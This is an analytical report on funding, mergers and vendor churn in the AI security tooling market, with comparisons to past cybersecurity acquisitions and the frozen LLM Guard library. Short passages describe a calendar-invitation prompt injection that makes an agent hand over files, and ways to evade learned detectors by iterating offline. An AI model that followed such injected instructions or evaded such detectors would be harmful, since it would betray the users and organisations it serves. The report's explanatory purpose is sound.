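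New Market Pitch defines its market more narrowly, as companies whose core activity is reducing harm and failures from AI systems. Its total is still more than twice $414 million, partly because it counts any disclosed share sale of $300,000 or more, while Software Strategies Blog counts only Series A, B and C rounds. It also includes companies that few people would call security vendors, such as LMArena, which ranks AI models by users' votes, and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally. Each raised $150 million in early 2026. New Market Pitch sells market reports, so it benefits from a market that looks active, but it publishes its rules.

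Professional databases also disagree. Crowdfund Insider's *Cybersecurity Venture Capital Activity Declined Sharply in Q3 2025* (2025) reports PitchBook's count of 158 cybersecurity deals worth $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025, the fewest deals since 2017. *Cybersecurity Funding Surges 37% in Q2 2025, Signaling Strongest Year Since 2022* (2025), by the recruitment firm Pinpoint Search Group, counts 95 rounds worth $2.95 billion in the same quarter, which its headline misprints as Q2. Pinpoint was comparing the quarter with a year earlier, when PitchBook's total was also low, so the surge and the multiyear low are less contradictory than they seem. PitchBook still counted 63 more deals and $350 million less funding than Pinpoint. A disagreement over whether to count Pinpoint's largest round, $340 million for the identity company ID.me, would explain nearly all of the funding gap.

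Small deals make it hard to count funding rounds consistently. Pinpoint Search Group's *Billions Back in Play* (2026) records 392 cybersecurity rounds in all of 2025, while Momentum Cyber's *Cybersecurity Market Review H1 2026* (2026) records 383 in the first half of 2026 alone. The dollar totals are much closer on an annual basis, at $13.97 billion for Pinpoint's full year and $7.5 billion for Momentum's half year. A $1 million round is easier to miss than a $100 million one, so the dollar totals are probably more reliable than the deal counts.

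Cybersecurity companies raised about $23.5 billion over two years, including Pinpoint's figure of $9.5 billion for 2024. Funding for tools that secure or test AI systems was between $0.4 billion and $1 billion, equivalent to 2% to 4% of that total. Using the $8.5 billion figure as evidence that investors have amply funded protection for AI overstates that funding by a factor of at least eight.

### Fewer, larger rounds

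In the third quarter of 2026, funding across the whole cybersecurity industry rose about 50% from the previous quarter while the number of deals fell at every stage, according to Pinpoint figures in Zorz's interview with Care. The 62 seed and Series A rounds made up 60% of all deals and raised $1.16 billion, an average of nearly $19 million each. Those figures imply about 103 deals in total, slightly more than the 95 Pinpoint counted a year earlier, so deal numbers were down only from a busy spring.

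*AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (Zorz, 2026) reports an analysis of PitchBook's American data by the investment firm DataTribe. Cybersecurity seed deals fell for the second quarter in a row, which DataTribe says may be ordinary variation, but AI security did better than the rest of the sector. Most of the AI security startups that raised seed money that quarter were building ways to secure agents.

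Seed-funded startups now find it harder to raise a Series A. DataTribe estimates that a strong Series A requires about $3 million in annual recurring revenue, compared with a rule of thumb of about $1 million a few years ago. Across all industries, the number of Series A rounds has stayed roughly flat since early 2025 while more startups have raised seed money. Some of the young companies in Prompt Security's directory will therefore run out of money even if their products work. An airline choosing a seed-funded guardrail vendor would learn more from asking how many months of cash the vendor has left than from looking at the size of its last round.

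New Market Pitch's figures show that AI safety funding has become more concentrated. The three largest rounds took 38% of the money in 2024, 48% in 2025 and 81.5% in the first five months of 2026. Guardrail specialists raised $51 million in four deals in 2024, $21 million in three deals in 2025, and nothing in the first five months of 2026. This decline fits Care's forecast that prompt filtering will end up inside larger products, but it's weak evidence because there were only nine deals of any kind in those five months and the categories overlap. New Market Pitch counts Fiddler under monitoring, for example, although Fiddler also sells models that block malicious prompts and harmful output.

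### Who bought whom

Many of the companies that raised money have since been acquired. Buyers often don't announce what they paid, so price data is incomplete. Software Strategies Blog estimates that Palo Alto Networks paid about $500 million for Protect AI, but says the price may have been as high as $700 million. Deutscher (2026), in *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* figure of $495 million for CrowdStrike's two November 2026 purchases combined, with Fiddler thought to account for about four-fifths.

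F5, which sells software for managing and securing network traffic, agreed in December 2026 to buy Zenity. Deutscher's *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M* (2026) gives the companies' own figure of $700 million, while Globes' *F5 to acquire Israeli cybersecurity co Zenity for $900m* (2026) reports $900 million. Dates can also be wrong, as when Software Strategies Blog places F5's purchase of CalypsoAI in January 2026, although F5 expected to close that deal by the end of September 2025.

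| Announced | Company bought | Main product | Buyer | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Robust Intelligence | Model testing and guardrails | Cisco | Not announced |
| April 2025 | Protect AI | Model scanning | Palo Alto Networks | Estimate: about $500 million, possibly up to $700 million (Software Strategies Blog) |
| August 2025 | Prompt Security | Guardrails | SentinelOne | Not announced |
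| September 2025 | Aim Security | Controls on employees' use of AI | Cato Networks | Not announced |
| September 2025 | CalypsoAI | Red-teaming and guardrails | F5 | $180 million (F5) |
| September 2025 | Pangea | Guardrails | CrowdStrike | Not announced |
| September 2025 | Lakera | Guardrails | Check Point | Not announced |
| July 2026 | Oasis Security | Identities and permissions for agents | Cyera | $1 billion (Zorz) |
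| November 2026 | Fiddler | Observability | CrowdStrike | Estimate: about $396 million, four-fifths of a reported $495 million (Deutscher) |
| November 2026 | Dreadnode | Red-teaming | CrowdStrike | Estimate: about $99 million, the remainder |
| December 2026 | Zenity | Monitoring and control of agents | F5 | Conflict: about $700 million (Deutscher) or $900 million (Globes) |

CrowdStrike and F5 account for five of these 11 deals. F5 (2026) also announced in June that it had acquired SurePath AI, which finds the AI tools in use on a company's network. A customer who left CalypsoAI for Zenity to avoid F5 would be back with F5 about 15 months later. Not every buyer is a security company. OpenAI, for example, bought Promptfoo.

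Every price in the table is above $90 million, the median Momentum Cyber found for cybersecurity acquisitions with disclosed prices in the first half of 2026. F5's own figure for Zenity exceeds the total investment New Market Pitch counted in AI safety companies in 2025. Vertex, a venture fund that backed Zenity in 2021 at a $15 million valuation, stands to make 20 to 30 times its initial investment, according to Globes. Returns like that support Haleliuk's earlier argument that acquisitions attract new founders and investors, at least for now.

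Software Strategies Blog advises security chiefs that well-funded startups will survive consolidation, but that looks like bad advice for a customer who wants an independent vendor. Oasis raised $120 million in March 2026 and agreed to sell in July. Zenity raised $125 million in August at a valuation of $500 million and agreed to sell in December. Fiddler raised $30 million in the first five months of 2026 and found a buyer in November. A large round may protect a startup from closing, but it also shows platform companies that others value the startup.

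### What F5 is buying in Zenity

Zenity's software maps the AI agents in a company's network, records which tools and data each one can use, and checks their actions against the customer's rules. If an agent breaks a rule, Zenity can block the action or shut down the agent. F5 expects Zenity to add $20 million to F5's revenue in the current fiscal year. The $700 million price is 35 times that amount, but this overstates the revenue multiple because F5 won't own Zenity for the whole year.

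F5 expects to complete the purchase between January and March 2027, so it would own Zenity for six to nine months of the fiscal year ending September 30. Revenue of $20 million in that time is equivalent to about $27 million a year if F5 owns Zenity for nine months, or $40 million if it owns it for six. On that basis, F5 is paying between 17.5 and 26 times annual revenue. Even if all $40 million were profit, F5 would earn less than 6% a year on its $700 million, and it plans to use a $500 million loan facility to help pay for the deal. Sales to existing customers can't justify the price, so F5 must expect Zenity's sales to grow a great deal.

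Otto (2026), in *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million*, explains where F5 thinks that growth will come from. An attacker might hide an instruction in a calendar invitation, which an employee's agent then reads and follows, handing over files. Nobody has clicked on anything, and the agent had permission for every step. F5's chief product officer, Kunal Anand, says that "F5 alone can enforce, but without agent context." Its equipment sits in the path of the traffic and could stop the transfer, but can't detect that the agent has departed from its job. Zenity has that context, but it works through connections to the platforms on which agents run, and can block only what each platform lets it block.

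By buying Zenity, F5 gets a description of what each agent should be doing, which it can feed into controls it already sells. It also gets more than 30 threat researchers and Zenity's models for spotting abnormal behavior, which F5 plans to train on the traffic it sees. F5 values the researchers enough to set aside shares to retain people. EconoTimes' *F5 Plans to Acquire Zenity for Approximately $700 Million* (2026) reports that these shares are in addition to the purchase price.

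The retention stock may also explain much of the disagreement between sources over that price. EconoTimes describes the deal as "cash-free, debt-free", and on such terms a buyer normally pays extra for money left in the company's account. Zenity had raised $125 million four months earlier. Globes reports $750 million in cash and $150 million in stock, which would fit a price of $700 million for the business, about $50 million for its cash in the bank, and $150 million in shares to keep the staff. This breakdown is a guess, but it would mean both sources could be right.

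F5's planned investment in engineering is some good news for Zenity's customers. Deutscher reports that F5 cut the midpoint of its forecast for the year's adjusted earnings per share by 4.1% because of this investment, and F5 doesn't expect its margins to start growing again until fiscal 2029. A buyer that only wanted to collect subscriptions would have no reason to do this. But the money is for combining Zenity with F5's products, so customers who already send their agents' traffic through F5 stand to gain most.

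### How long a vendor stays independent

A regularly updated directory can't be used to measure vendor churn, because companies that close can disappear from it. A proper measure would trace what happened to every vendor on a market map from 2023 or 2024. Shorter lists give a rough idea. Software Strategies Blog counts 13 companies that raised money to secure AI systems in 2024 and 2025, and names six of them. Two of those six, Lakera and Prompt Security, had agreed to sell by the end of 2025, a rate of about 18% a year. New Market Pitch names nine companies that raised money in the first five months of 2026, and at least one, Fiddler, had agreed to sell by November.

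These lists are too short for a reliable estimate, and they cover only companies that had recently raised money. Startups without investors are less likely to make news when they sell, and much less likely when they close. An exit rate of 20% a year is therefore a reasonable figure for illustration, where an exit means that the vendor closes or gets a new owner. If the rate stays constant and vendors exit independently of one another, the chance that all of them are still independent is

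P = (1 − q)^(n × t)

where q is the yearly exit rate, n is the number of vendors and t is the number of years. With one vendor and three years, P is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. Suppose the airline buys its model scanner, its guardrail and its observability tool from three different startups. The chance that all three are still independent after three years is 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51, or 13%. At an exit rate of 10% it would be 39%, and at 30% only 4%. An airline that buys from several specialists should expect to deal with at least one change of owner or closure during an ordinary three-year contract.

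Suppose instead that all three startups sell guardrails, and the airline uses one and sees the others as possible replacements. It then needs only one of the three to remain independent. Each has a 49% chance of exiting within three years, so the chance of losing all three is 0.49 × 0.49 × 0.49, or about 12%. This fairly encouraging result is the basis of the case for many competing startups.

But the 12% figure depends heavily on the assumption that exits are independent, and the run of purchases in the summer of 2025 suggests that they may not be. If all three guardrail companies always sold or closed together, the chance of losing all of them would be 49%, the same as for a single vendor. The real figure lies between 12% and 49%. Customers could lower it by choosing backup vendors that different acquirers would want, or by including one that isn't looking for an acquirer.

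## What earlier cybersecurity mergers show

In November 2018, Bill Crowell, a venture capitalist and former deputy director of the US National Security Agency, predicted that the number of cybersecurity companies would halve within five to seven years. He expected larger firms to buy many of them and others to go out of business, according to CyberScoop's *Consolidation is coming for the cybersecurity industry*. By the end of that period in late 2025, many companies had merged, but there were almost certainly more of them than when he made the forecast.

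### Whether the industry has consolidated

The most useful count of security vendors comes from Richard Stiennon, a former Gartner analyst whose firm, IT-Harvest, sells a database of them. SC Magazine's *The Entire IT Security Industry* gives his total for 2020 as 2,337. SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity tool sprawl is out of control* later put it above 3,700, and Stiennon (2026), in *Announcing the 2026 Cyber 150*, refers to more than 4,000.

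Vendor totals from different sources aren't comparable. 451 Research (2019) mentioned suggestions that there were more than 1,200 vendors. A year later the same firm's analysts, Bekker, Crawford and colleagues (2020), put the number at about 3,500, although the industry did not triple in a year. Some of the increase in Stiennon's count must also come from finding companies that already existed, but if the number of vendors had halved, better searching could hardly have produced a 70% rise.

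Mergers have become more common too. Bekker and colleagues counted about 50 a year from 2002 to 2004, 76 a year from 2005 to 2013, and 141 in 2019. *Cybersecurity Almanac*, by McAlpine, Yegikyan and Pollock (2026) of the investment bank Momentum Cyber, uses a broader count and reports more than twice as many in 2025 as in 2019. Its figures for seed and Series A rounds roughly indicate how many young companies are entering the market.

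| Year | Mergers | Seed and Series A rounds | Rounds per merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 193 | 515 | 2.7 |
| 2020 | 177 | 446 | 2.5 |
| 2021 | 292 | 628 | 2.2 |
| 2022 | 277 | 656 | 2.4 |
| 2023 | 276 | 619 | 2.2 |
| 2024 | 329 | 696 | 2.1 |
| 2025 | 400 | 562 | 1.4 |

Sources differ on whether 2025 was a record year for cybersecurity mergers. SecurityWeek's *426 Cybersecurity M&A Deals Announced in 2025* puts the year's total below the 455 deals the site counted in 2022. Axios (2025), using PitchBook's data, found almost no change from 2024 in purchases by companies. The pace seems to have held since then. Kovacs (2026), in *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*, counts 37 deals in October 2026, close to SecurityWeek's monthly average for 2025.

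McAlpine and colleagues counted 1,574 mergers from 2021 to 2025. If each one removed a company from Stiennon's list while the list grew by about 1,660, some 3,200 companies must have joined it, or roughly 600 a year. The true number of new product companies is lower, partly because 126 of the 400 companies bought in 2025 sold security services.

Haleliuk's older argument, that more companies enter the industry each year than leave by merging, therefore holds for most of this period but looks weaker in 2025. The Trident Radar, a newsletter, counts 190 shutdowns that year. With the 400 mergers, that makes 590 departures, slightly more than the number of early-stage funding rounds. Many startups never raise outside money, so arrivals probably still exceeded departures, but by less than before.

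Those 590 departures equal about 15% of Stiennon's 4,000 vendors. The Trident Radar's higher count of mergers and buyouts would make it 20%. These percentages are rough because the figures come from different lists. Still, they suggest that the 20% exit rate used to illustrate the risk from AI security startups isn't far above the rate customers of ordinary security companies already face.

Haleliuk's newer case for consolidation relies on a chart in Venture in Security that traces about 200 companies to 11 owners. Cisco bought more than 40 of them, and Palo Alto Networks is made up of 37. Palo Alto's chief executive had earlier been sceptical of single suppliers, and Axios' *Palo Alto Networks CEO* (2018) quoted him as saying "No one company can create all the innovation". Palo Alto bought three companies that year and five in 2019.

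The chart starts with 11 successful companies and works backwards through the firms they bought, leaving out all the others, so it was bound to show many firms becoming few. Two hundred purchases over 20 years is ten a year, in an industry that Haleliuk estimates has more than 5,000 startups. The size of recent deals, such as Google's $32 billion purchase of Wiz, supports his argument better. McAlpine and colleagues found that the total value of mergers rose from $26 billion in 2024 to $96 billion in 2025. Revenue and customers may therefore be concentrating in fewer companies even though the number of vendors keeps rising.

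In *A Reality Check*, an early 2024 podcast from Redefining CyberSecurity, Stiennon says he thinks most people misuse the word "consolidation." He reserves it for competitors buying one another until only a few remain, as American carmakers did. By that definition, Symantec buying McAfee would have counted, but Symantec buying a startup in a new field doesn't. He finds one clear case in consumer antivirus software, where the company that kept Symantec's consumer products bought Avira and Avast, which already owned AVG. He says the company makes over $1 million in revenue per employee, largely from people who pay $25 to $39 a year and don't know how to unsubscribe.

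Stiennon also accepts that one product can replace several when all the traffic passes through it. Firewall makers added web filtering and intrusion detection because their equipment already read the data. An AI gateway is in the same position, so by his reasoning guardrails could consolidate while red-teaming, which doesn't need to sit in the path of the traffic, stays fragmented.

Businesses have kept buying standalone security products even though many say they want fewer suppliers. Dark Reading's *Note to Security Vendors* reports that three-quarters of businesses planned to reduce the number of security vendors they used, up from 29% in 2020. But in a survey by the research firm Omdia, more than 80% of respondents had added standalone products in the year to spring 2023, as Eric Parizo explains on the same podcast as Stiennon. Jones's *Gartner* quotes an analyst who calls the market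 "always consolidating but never consolidated". New threats evidently lead companies to buy new tools faster than they can retire old ones.

### Symantec and McAfee under new owners

An industry can keep growing while individual customers do badly. A former Gartner analyst writing for Trend Micro, itself a platform company, calls users "the victims of vendor consolidation" because they could never tell which tool would lose support next. Symantec and McAfee, the two best-known names in antivirus, show that a sale can affect customers of the same company differently.

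Bekker and colleagues recorded 55 acquisitions by Symantec since 2002, more than by any other security vendor. One was Blue Coat, which filtered companies' web traffic and cost $4.65 billion, according to Fortune (2016). In August 2019, Symantec agreed to sell its enterprise business, including Blue Coat, to the chipmaker Broadcom for $10.7 billion. The sale closed that November, so Blue Coat's customers saw its owner change twice in a little over three years.

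Broadcom told investors that it would cut more than $1 billion a year in costs from the Symantec business it acquired, which had annual revenue of about $2.3 billion. It planned to concentrate on the world's largest companies. In early 2020, smaller customers and resellers complained that they couldn't get renewal quotes or reach support staff. Broadcom also sold Symantec's security services arm to Accenture that year. The main products survived, and the largest customers may have noticed little change, but smaller customers could have been left with a working product and no support.

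The chipmaker Intel announced in August 2010 that it would buy McAfee for $7.68 billion, and completed the purchase in February 2011. It hoped to build security into its processors, but the plan produced little that customers wanted to buy, and Intel began to shrink the product range. In October 2015, it told users of McAfee's hosted email filter that the service would end in January 2017, and directed them to a rival, Proofpoint. McAfee had acquired the filter in 2009 when it bought a smaller company, MX Logic. Users had about 15 months to move, but they still had to find and install a replacement.

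In 2016, Intel agreed to sell 51% of its McAfee business to the investment firm TPG, valuing the whole business at $4.2 billion, 45% less than Intel had paid. McAfee became a separate company again in April 2017. In 2021, it sold its enterprise business for $4 billion to another investment firm, which merged it with FireEye's products and renamed the result Trellix. Control of McAfee's endpoint protection had changed three times between 2010 and the end of 2021, but a company that bought the software in 2010 could still be using it.

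### Cylance's fall in price and IronNet's closure

Cylance is the closest of these cases to an AI safety vendor. It sold antivirus software that used machine learning to judge whether a file was malicious, while older products mostly compared files with a list of known threats. BlackBerry, which had moved from making phones to selling software, agreed in November 2018 to buy Cylance for $1.4 billion and completed the deal in February 2019.

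Five months later, researchers at the Australian firm Skylight Cyber found that when they added text from a popular video game to the end of malicious files, Cylance's model classified most of them as harmless. The model had apparently learned to classify anything that resembled the game as safe. BlackBerry issued a fix within days. The flaw almost certainly predated the sale, so it is little evidence of how well BlackBerry managed the product, but it shows why a learned detector needs an owner with the staff to repair it quickly.

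BlackBerry kept selling and updating Cylance while CrowdStrike and SentinelOne took much of the market. In December 2024, BlackBerry agreed to sell the business to Arctic Wolf, which monitors customers' systems for attacks, for $160 million in cash, before adjustments, and about 5.5 million Arctic Wolf shares. The cash was about 11% of what BlackBerry had paid for Cylance. Arctic Wolf wasn't publicly traded, so its shares are hard to value, but they can't have made up more than a small part of the difference.

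Customers did much better than BlackBerry's shareholders. Arctic Wolf wanted its own endpoint product and built it on Cylance, so users kept a supported tool under a new name. A collapse in price can help customers if it moves a neglected product to a company that needs it, though they will still have spent years with a product that improved more slowly than its rivals.

IronNet's customers had no such buyer. Keith Alexander, a former director of the National Security Agency, founded the company in 2014. It watched customers' networks for suspicious behavior and shared alerts anonymously, so that power companies, for example, could learn of attacks on one another. It went public in August 2021 in a deal that valued it at about $1.2 billion. Four months later, it cut its forecast of annual recurring revenue from $75 million to $30 million.

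At the end of September 2023, IronNet stopped nearly all its operations and dismissed its remaining employees. It filed for bankruptcy protection on October 12 with new funding from C5 Capital, one of its investors, and returned in early 2024 as a much smaller private company. For at least those two weeks, nobody was paid to monitor the alerts. Each customer that left also made the service less useful to the rest, because fewer networks contributed warnings. Guardrails that learn from customers' traffic have the same weakness, so their quality could start to fall as customers leave, well before the vendor runs out of cash.

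Intel, Broadcom and BlackBerry all came from outside the mainstream security business, which was common at the time. Of the 141 deals that Bekker and colleagues counted in 2019, 43 involved buyers whose main business was not security, and 43 more involved private equity. The buyers of AI security startups are more often security companies such as CrowdStrike and Check Point, which have customers who already want this kind of product and salespeople who understand it. The older cases may therefore make the prospects look somewhat worse than they are.

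### Duo under Cisco

Cisco's purchase of Duo Security in 2018 went well for customers. CyberScoop reported the price as $2.35 billion. Duo checks that people logging in are who they claim to be, usually by sending a request to their phone. Cisco kept Duo's name, its free version for small teams, and its support for logins to other companies' software. In 2023, the cheapest paid plan cost $3 per user per month, the same as before the sale. In 2025, Cisco was adding features that let Duo manage employees' identities as well as check them.

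Haleliuk writes in Venture in Security that Cisco often lets acquired companies continue as separate business units, while Palo Alto Networks tends to integrate them into its platform. Separation probably helped Duo. Its login check would have lost much of its value if it had worked only with Cisco's products, so Cisco had a commercial reason to keep it compatible with other companies' products.

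An acquisition by Cisco doesn't guarantee that a product will survive, however. Cisco bought Protego Networks, which made a system for collecting and analysing security alerts, in 2004 and stopped selling the product in 2011. Customers of Robust Intelligence, the AI testing company Cisco bought in 2024, could reasonably ask which of the two cases theirs will resemble. It would be an encouraging sign if Cisco kept the tool available to companies that use none of its other equipment.

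### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

Large vendors whose main business is security can also fail their customers. CrowdStrike, one such vendor, disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers on July 19, 2024, by Microsoft's estimate.

CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can detect and stop almost anything. It receives frequent small files that describe new attacks. That morning's file contained a rule that used 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. The mismatch had gone unnoticed because earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st. The new rule checked that value, so the software read past the end of its list into memory it wasn't supposed to use. Because the fault was in the kernel, it stopped the whole computer instead of closing a single program. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

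CrowdStrike's automatic check had approved the file because it was also designed for 21 inputs. The company then sent the file to every customer at once instead of trying it on a small group first. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but someone had to start many of the computers in a special mode and delete it by hand. Parametrix, which models the cost of technology failures for insurers, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its own cost at around $500 million.

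Security tools need frequent updates to stay reliable, but in this case an update caused the damage. A guardrail vendor faces the same trade-off. Testing every new rule for a week leaves customers exposed to the attack in the meantime, but releasing it everywhere within minutes exposes all of them to any mistake in the rule.

Having many vendors limits how far such a mistake can spread. Suppose 100 airlines each face a 1% chance per year that a bad update will disable their guardrail. If they use 100 unrelated vendors, about one airline a year has to switch off its agent. If they all use the same vendor, about once a century all 100 have to switch off their agents at the same time. Each airline's risk is the same in both cases, but passengers are worse off in the second because they can't rebook with a competitor.

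A large vendor could reduce the 1% by spending more on testing. CrowdStrike had the money to do so but introduced staged releases only after the outage. It still kept about 97% of its subscription revenue in the following quarters, so the commercial penalty was small. Separate vendors can also share dependencies. If most of the 100 vendors built their guardrails on the same model or ran them on the same cloud service, a single failure could still reach most of their customers.

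### CrowdStrike and Zscaler

On November 23, 2026, CrowdStrike agreed to buy Zscaler, whose products control what employees, applications and AI agents can connect to, for about $43.9 billion in shares. Alspach (2026), in *CrowdStrike To Acquire Zscaler In $43.9B Blockbuster Cybersecurity Deal*, reports that it would be the largest purchase ever of a cybersecurity company, ahead of Google's purchase of Wiz. The companies expect to close the deal between August 2027 and January 2028. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, said he saw a path to becoming "the largest AI safety and security company".

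The two products fit together fairly well. CrowdStrike's records what an agent does on the computer where it runs, and Zscaler's controls what the agent can reach over the network. *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in network security expansion* (Otto, 2026) explains that CrowdStrike plans to combine the two products' records, so that an investigator could follow an agent's actions and connections together. CrowdStrike also plans to sell everything under one contract, and hopes to reach about 8,000 Zscaler customers that don't yet buy from it.

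By Stiennon's definition, the deal is mostly not consolidation, because CrowdStrike and Zscaler began in different fields and have long been partners. But Alspach notes that both have expanded into protection for AI. An airline would no longer be able to have the two companies bid against each other for a contract to secure its AI agents. The deal could therefore reduce competition more in AI safety tooling than in the companies' original businesses.

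Some customers' vendors would be changing owners for the second time. Zscaler bought Red Canary, which monitors customers' systems for attacks, for about $675 million in 2025, and SecurityWeek reported that Red Canary would at first run as a separate unit. Zscaler also bought SPLX, an AI red-teaming startup, that November. Once it owned Zscaler, CrowdStrike would have both SPLX and Dreadnode, and it's hard to see why it would maintain two red-teaming products indefinitely.

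Shareholders and regulators still have to approve the deal. Until it closes, the companies must operate separately, and Zscaler's customers may have to renew contracts without knowing which products will continue. Jay Chaudhry, Zscaler's founder, is due to keep running its business and join CrowdStrike's board, which reduces the risk of a sudden change. After the outage, customers of both companies have reason to ask whether a faulty update in one product could disable the other. Buying from two vendors currently offers some protection against that.

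### How far the comparison holds for AI tools

Attackers have always changed their methods quickly, and antivirus companies have issued daily updates for decades. AI safety tools face the same problem, but the larger difference is how often the systems they protect change. Microsoft supported Windows 10 for ten years after its 2015 release, and during that time an endpoint product could rely on much of the system staying the same. The airline might replace the model behind its agent several times during a single contract, and each new model can respond differently to the same attack.

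Neglect should therefore harm AI safety tools sooner than it harmed earlier security products. BlackBerry agreed to sell Cylance six years after agreeing to buy it, and the product was still useful. Sangfor's guardrail encountered 15 new threats in two months, a pace that would produce about 45 in half a year. An owner that moved the engineers to other work for those six months might leave customers with a badly outdated guardrail, even if it later resumed updates. Earlier cybersecurity mergers probably understate this risk for acquired AI tools.

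Symantec and McAfee also had millions of users and years of subscription income when they were sold, so a new owner could cut spending, raise prices and still collect money for a long time. Most AI security startups have too little revenue to make that worthwhile. Their customers have more to fear from a buyer that absorbs the useful parts into its own platform and retires the rest. Symantec may be a better guide to what happens to customers of today's platform companies in ten or fifteen years, if growth slows and a cost-cutter buys one of them.

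AI developers compete with the vendors that protect their models, and cybersecurity has two precedents with different outcomes. Microsoft began giving away antivirus protection with Windows, and Stiennon argues that consumer antivirus companies can't compete with a free product. Amazon, Microsoft and Google added security features to their cloud services. Bekker and colleagues thought these would be enough for many customers, but that others would still need outside products with consistent controls across several clouds.

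Wiz's success despite those built-in features suggests that outside vendors do best when customers use several suppliers. If the airline's agent runs on one developer's model and its fraud checks on another's, neither developer has much reason to build a guardrail that works well for both. If the airline uses only one model, an outside vendor may find it hard to beat the built-in guardrail on price.

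But AI developers have more control over their competitors than this comparison implies. A developer can study a model's internal workings and retrain it when it misbehaves, whereas an outside vendor often sees only the model's inputs and outputs. The developer can also change the model without warning, and the vendor then has to find out what no longer works. Security companies have had a milder version of this problem with Microsoft. After the CrowdStrike outage, Microsoft began building a way for their products to run outside the Windows kernel. That should make crashes less likely, but it also gives Microsoft more control over how its competitors' products operate.

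AI developers can also buy the toolmakers, as OpenAI did with Promptfoo. Kovacs lists Anthropic and Cohere among the companies that announced significant cybersecurity deals in October 2026. A red-teaming tool owned by a developer might still test rival models fairly, but its reports on the developer's own models would be harder to trust.

Stiennon predicted that AI security would stop being a separate industry by the end of 2026, because all security products would have AI in them (quoted by Breen in *'Platformisation is a myth.' According to Long Standing Cyber Analyst*). Vendors may come to defend ordinary computers this way, but their products won't necessarily protect AI systems too. Weeks before Stiennon's deadline, F5 was still willing to pay hundreds of millions of dollars for a company that does little besides protect AI systems.

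## What customers keep when a vendor is bought or closes

After a vendor is bought or closes, its product can continue under its own name, become part of a larger product, disappear, or remain available without updates. Customers can easily miss that updates have stopped, because the software still runs and nobody has to tell them.

Weights & Biases, which sells tools for testing and monitoring AI systems, was still operating under its own name months after the cloud company CoreWeave bought it in 2025. Its products at that point included agent monitoring and protection against prompt attacks, as well as services that run on CoreWeave's computers.

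Cisco folded Robust Intelligence's model testing and guardrails into a larger product, AI Defense, in 2025. CBINEWS's *CrowdStrike收购两家AI安全初创，据报耗资4.95亿美元* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike plans to put Dreadnode's technology into Falcon Guardian, which finds the agents a company runs and checks them against security standards. Falcon Guardian will use the weaknesses Dreadnode discovers to suggest fixes. This suits customers who want Falcon Guardian anyway, but those who wanted only the red-teaming may have to buy the larger product or leave.

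Other products end or stop receiving updates. NannyML, which made observability tools, was shutting down in June 2025 to join another company, Soda, according to Juan Luis (2025). LLM Guard, a free guardrail, improved under its first buyer, although the buyer kept the best new work for a paid product. The updates later stopped.

### LLM Guard from purchase to archive

Neal Swaelens and Oleksandr Yaremchuk founded Laiyer AI, the startup that built LLM Guard. The software is a library of separate checks, called scanners, that a company runs on its own servers. According to Cankurt's *LLM Guard*, 15 scanners examine what a user types and 20 examine the model's reply. The airline could have used one scanner to spot prompt injection, another to replace passengers' names with placeholders before the text reached the model, and a third to put the names back afterwards.

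Protect AI (2024) announced on January 31, 2024 that it had bought Laiyer AI. Users had downloaded Laiyer AI's free library more than 13,000 times in 30 days, and LangChain, a popular kit for building AI applications, used it as its default security scanner. Protect AI promised a paid version with more features. It described the free version as "freely available today" but made no commitment about how long it would be maintained.

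At first the free version improved. The file history of Protect AI's *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* shows that a second version of the prompt-injection detector was online by April 22, less than twelve weeks after the announcement. Protect AI's *NEW to LLM Guard* explains that the staff built it after users reported the first detector's shortcomings in the project's chat group. The staff assembled more than 300,000 prompts, used them to find the old detector's errors, and generated new training examples to correct them. They tested the new version on over 20,000 attacks kept out of the training data.

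The new detector was narrower in that the staff had removed most jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety training. They wanted a separate detector for those. They also planned to reserve more accurate detectors, including some that could handle long documents, for paying customers.

Releases then slowed. Snyk's *llm-guard* dates version 0.3.15 to August 22, 2024, and pepy.tech's *llm-guard* dates version 0.3.16, the last one, to May 19, 2025. That final release came after Palo Alto Networks agreed to buy Protect AI in April but before it completed the purchase in July. The nine-month gap suggests that the free library had already lost priority while Protect AI was independent. Palo Alto could still have restarted the work, but no new version followed. DEV.co's *llm-guard* dates the repository's last update to December 15, 2025, and counts 37 open issues.

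In May 2026, a year after the last release, the description of Protect AI's *LLM Guard* still read "we're constantly improving and updating the repository". In June, pepy.tech counted about 270,000 downloads in 30 days, some 20 times the figure Protect AI gave when it bought the library. Many of these were probably automatic, since a program that is rebuilt every night may download the package each time. The count therefore doesn't measure the number of customers, but plenty of companies were evidently still using the library. Nearly 40% of downloads over the previous quarter were of older versions that lacked the last round of fixes.

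According to Ben's *LLM Guard Is Archived*, the repository became read-only on July 9, 2026. Ben works for Grepture, which sells a replacement and gains if users worry. However, Cankurt's review, updated that October, confirms the archiving, though not the exact day. It also reports Protect AI's statement that it no longer maintains the library or its detection models. The last release came nearly 14 months before the archiving.

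### Why a frozen detector gets worse

LLM Guard still installs and still blocks the attacks it learned to recognise. Its injection scanner scores each message using patterns from its training data and blocks those that score above a set limit, so an attack in an unfamiliar form can get through. Other scanners have the same weakness for simpler reasons. Ben points out that when an AI provider introduces a new access key format, a scanner that looks for leaked keys can't recognise them until somebody adds the format.

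Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks of the kinds it was trained on and 40% of newer ones. If newer kinds make up 30% of all attacks after a year, it catches 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40%, or 75%. If they make up 60% after two years, it catches 60%. It then misses 40% of attacks, up from 10% at the start, although the software hasn't changed.

Those figures are invented, and real attackers would probably do better because they don't choose their methods at random. LLM Guard's detectors are public, so an attacker can download one, try variations in private until one gets through, and then use that variation against every company still running the same version. With a maintained guardrail, the trick works only until the vendor finds out about it. At the rate Sangfor's guardrail encountered new threats, about 100 would have appeared between LLM Guard's last release and its archiving, though one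 Chinese vendor's traffic may not be typical.

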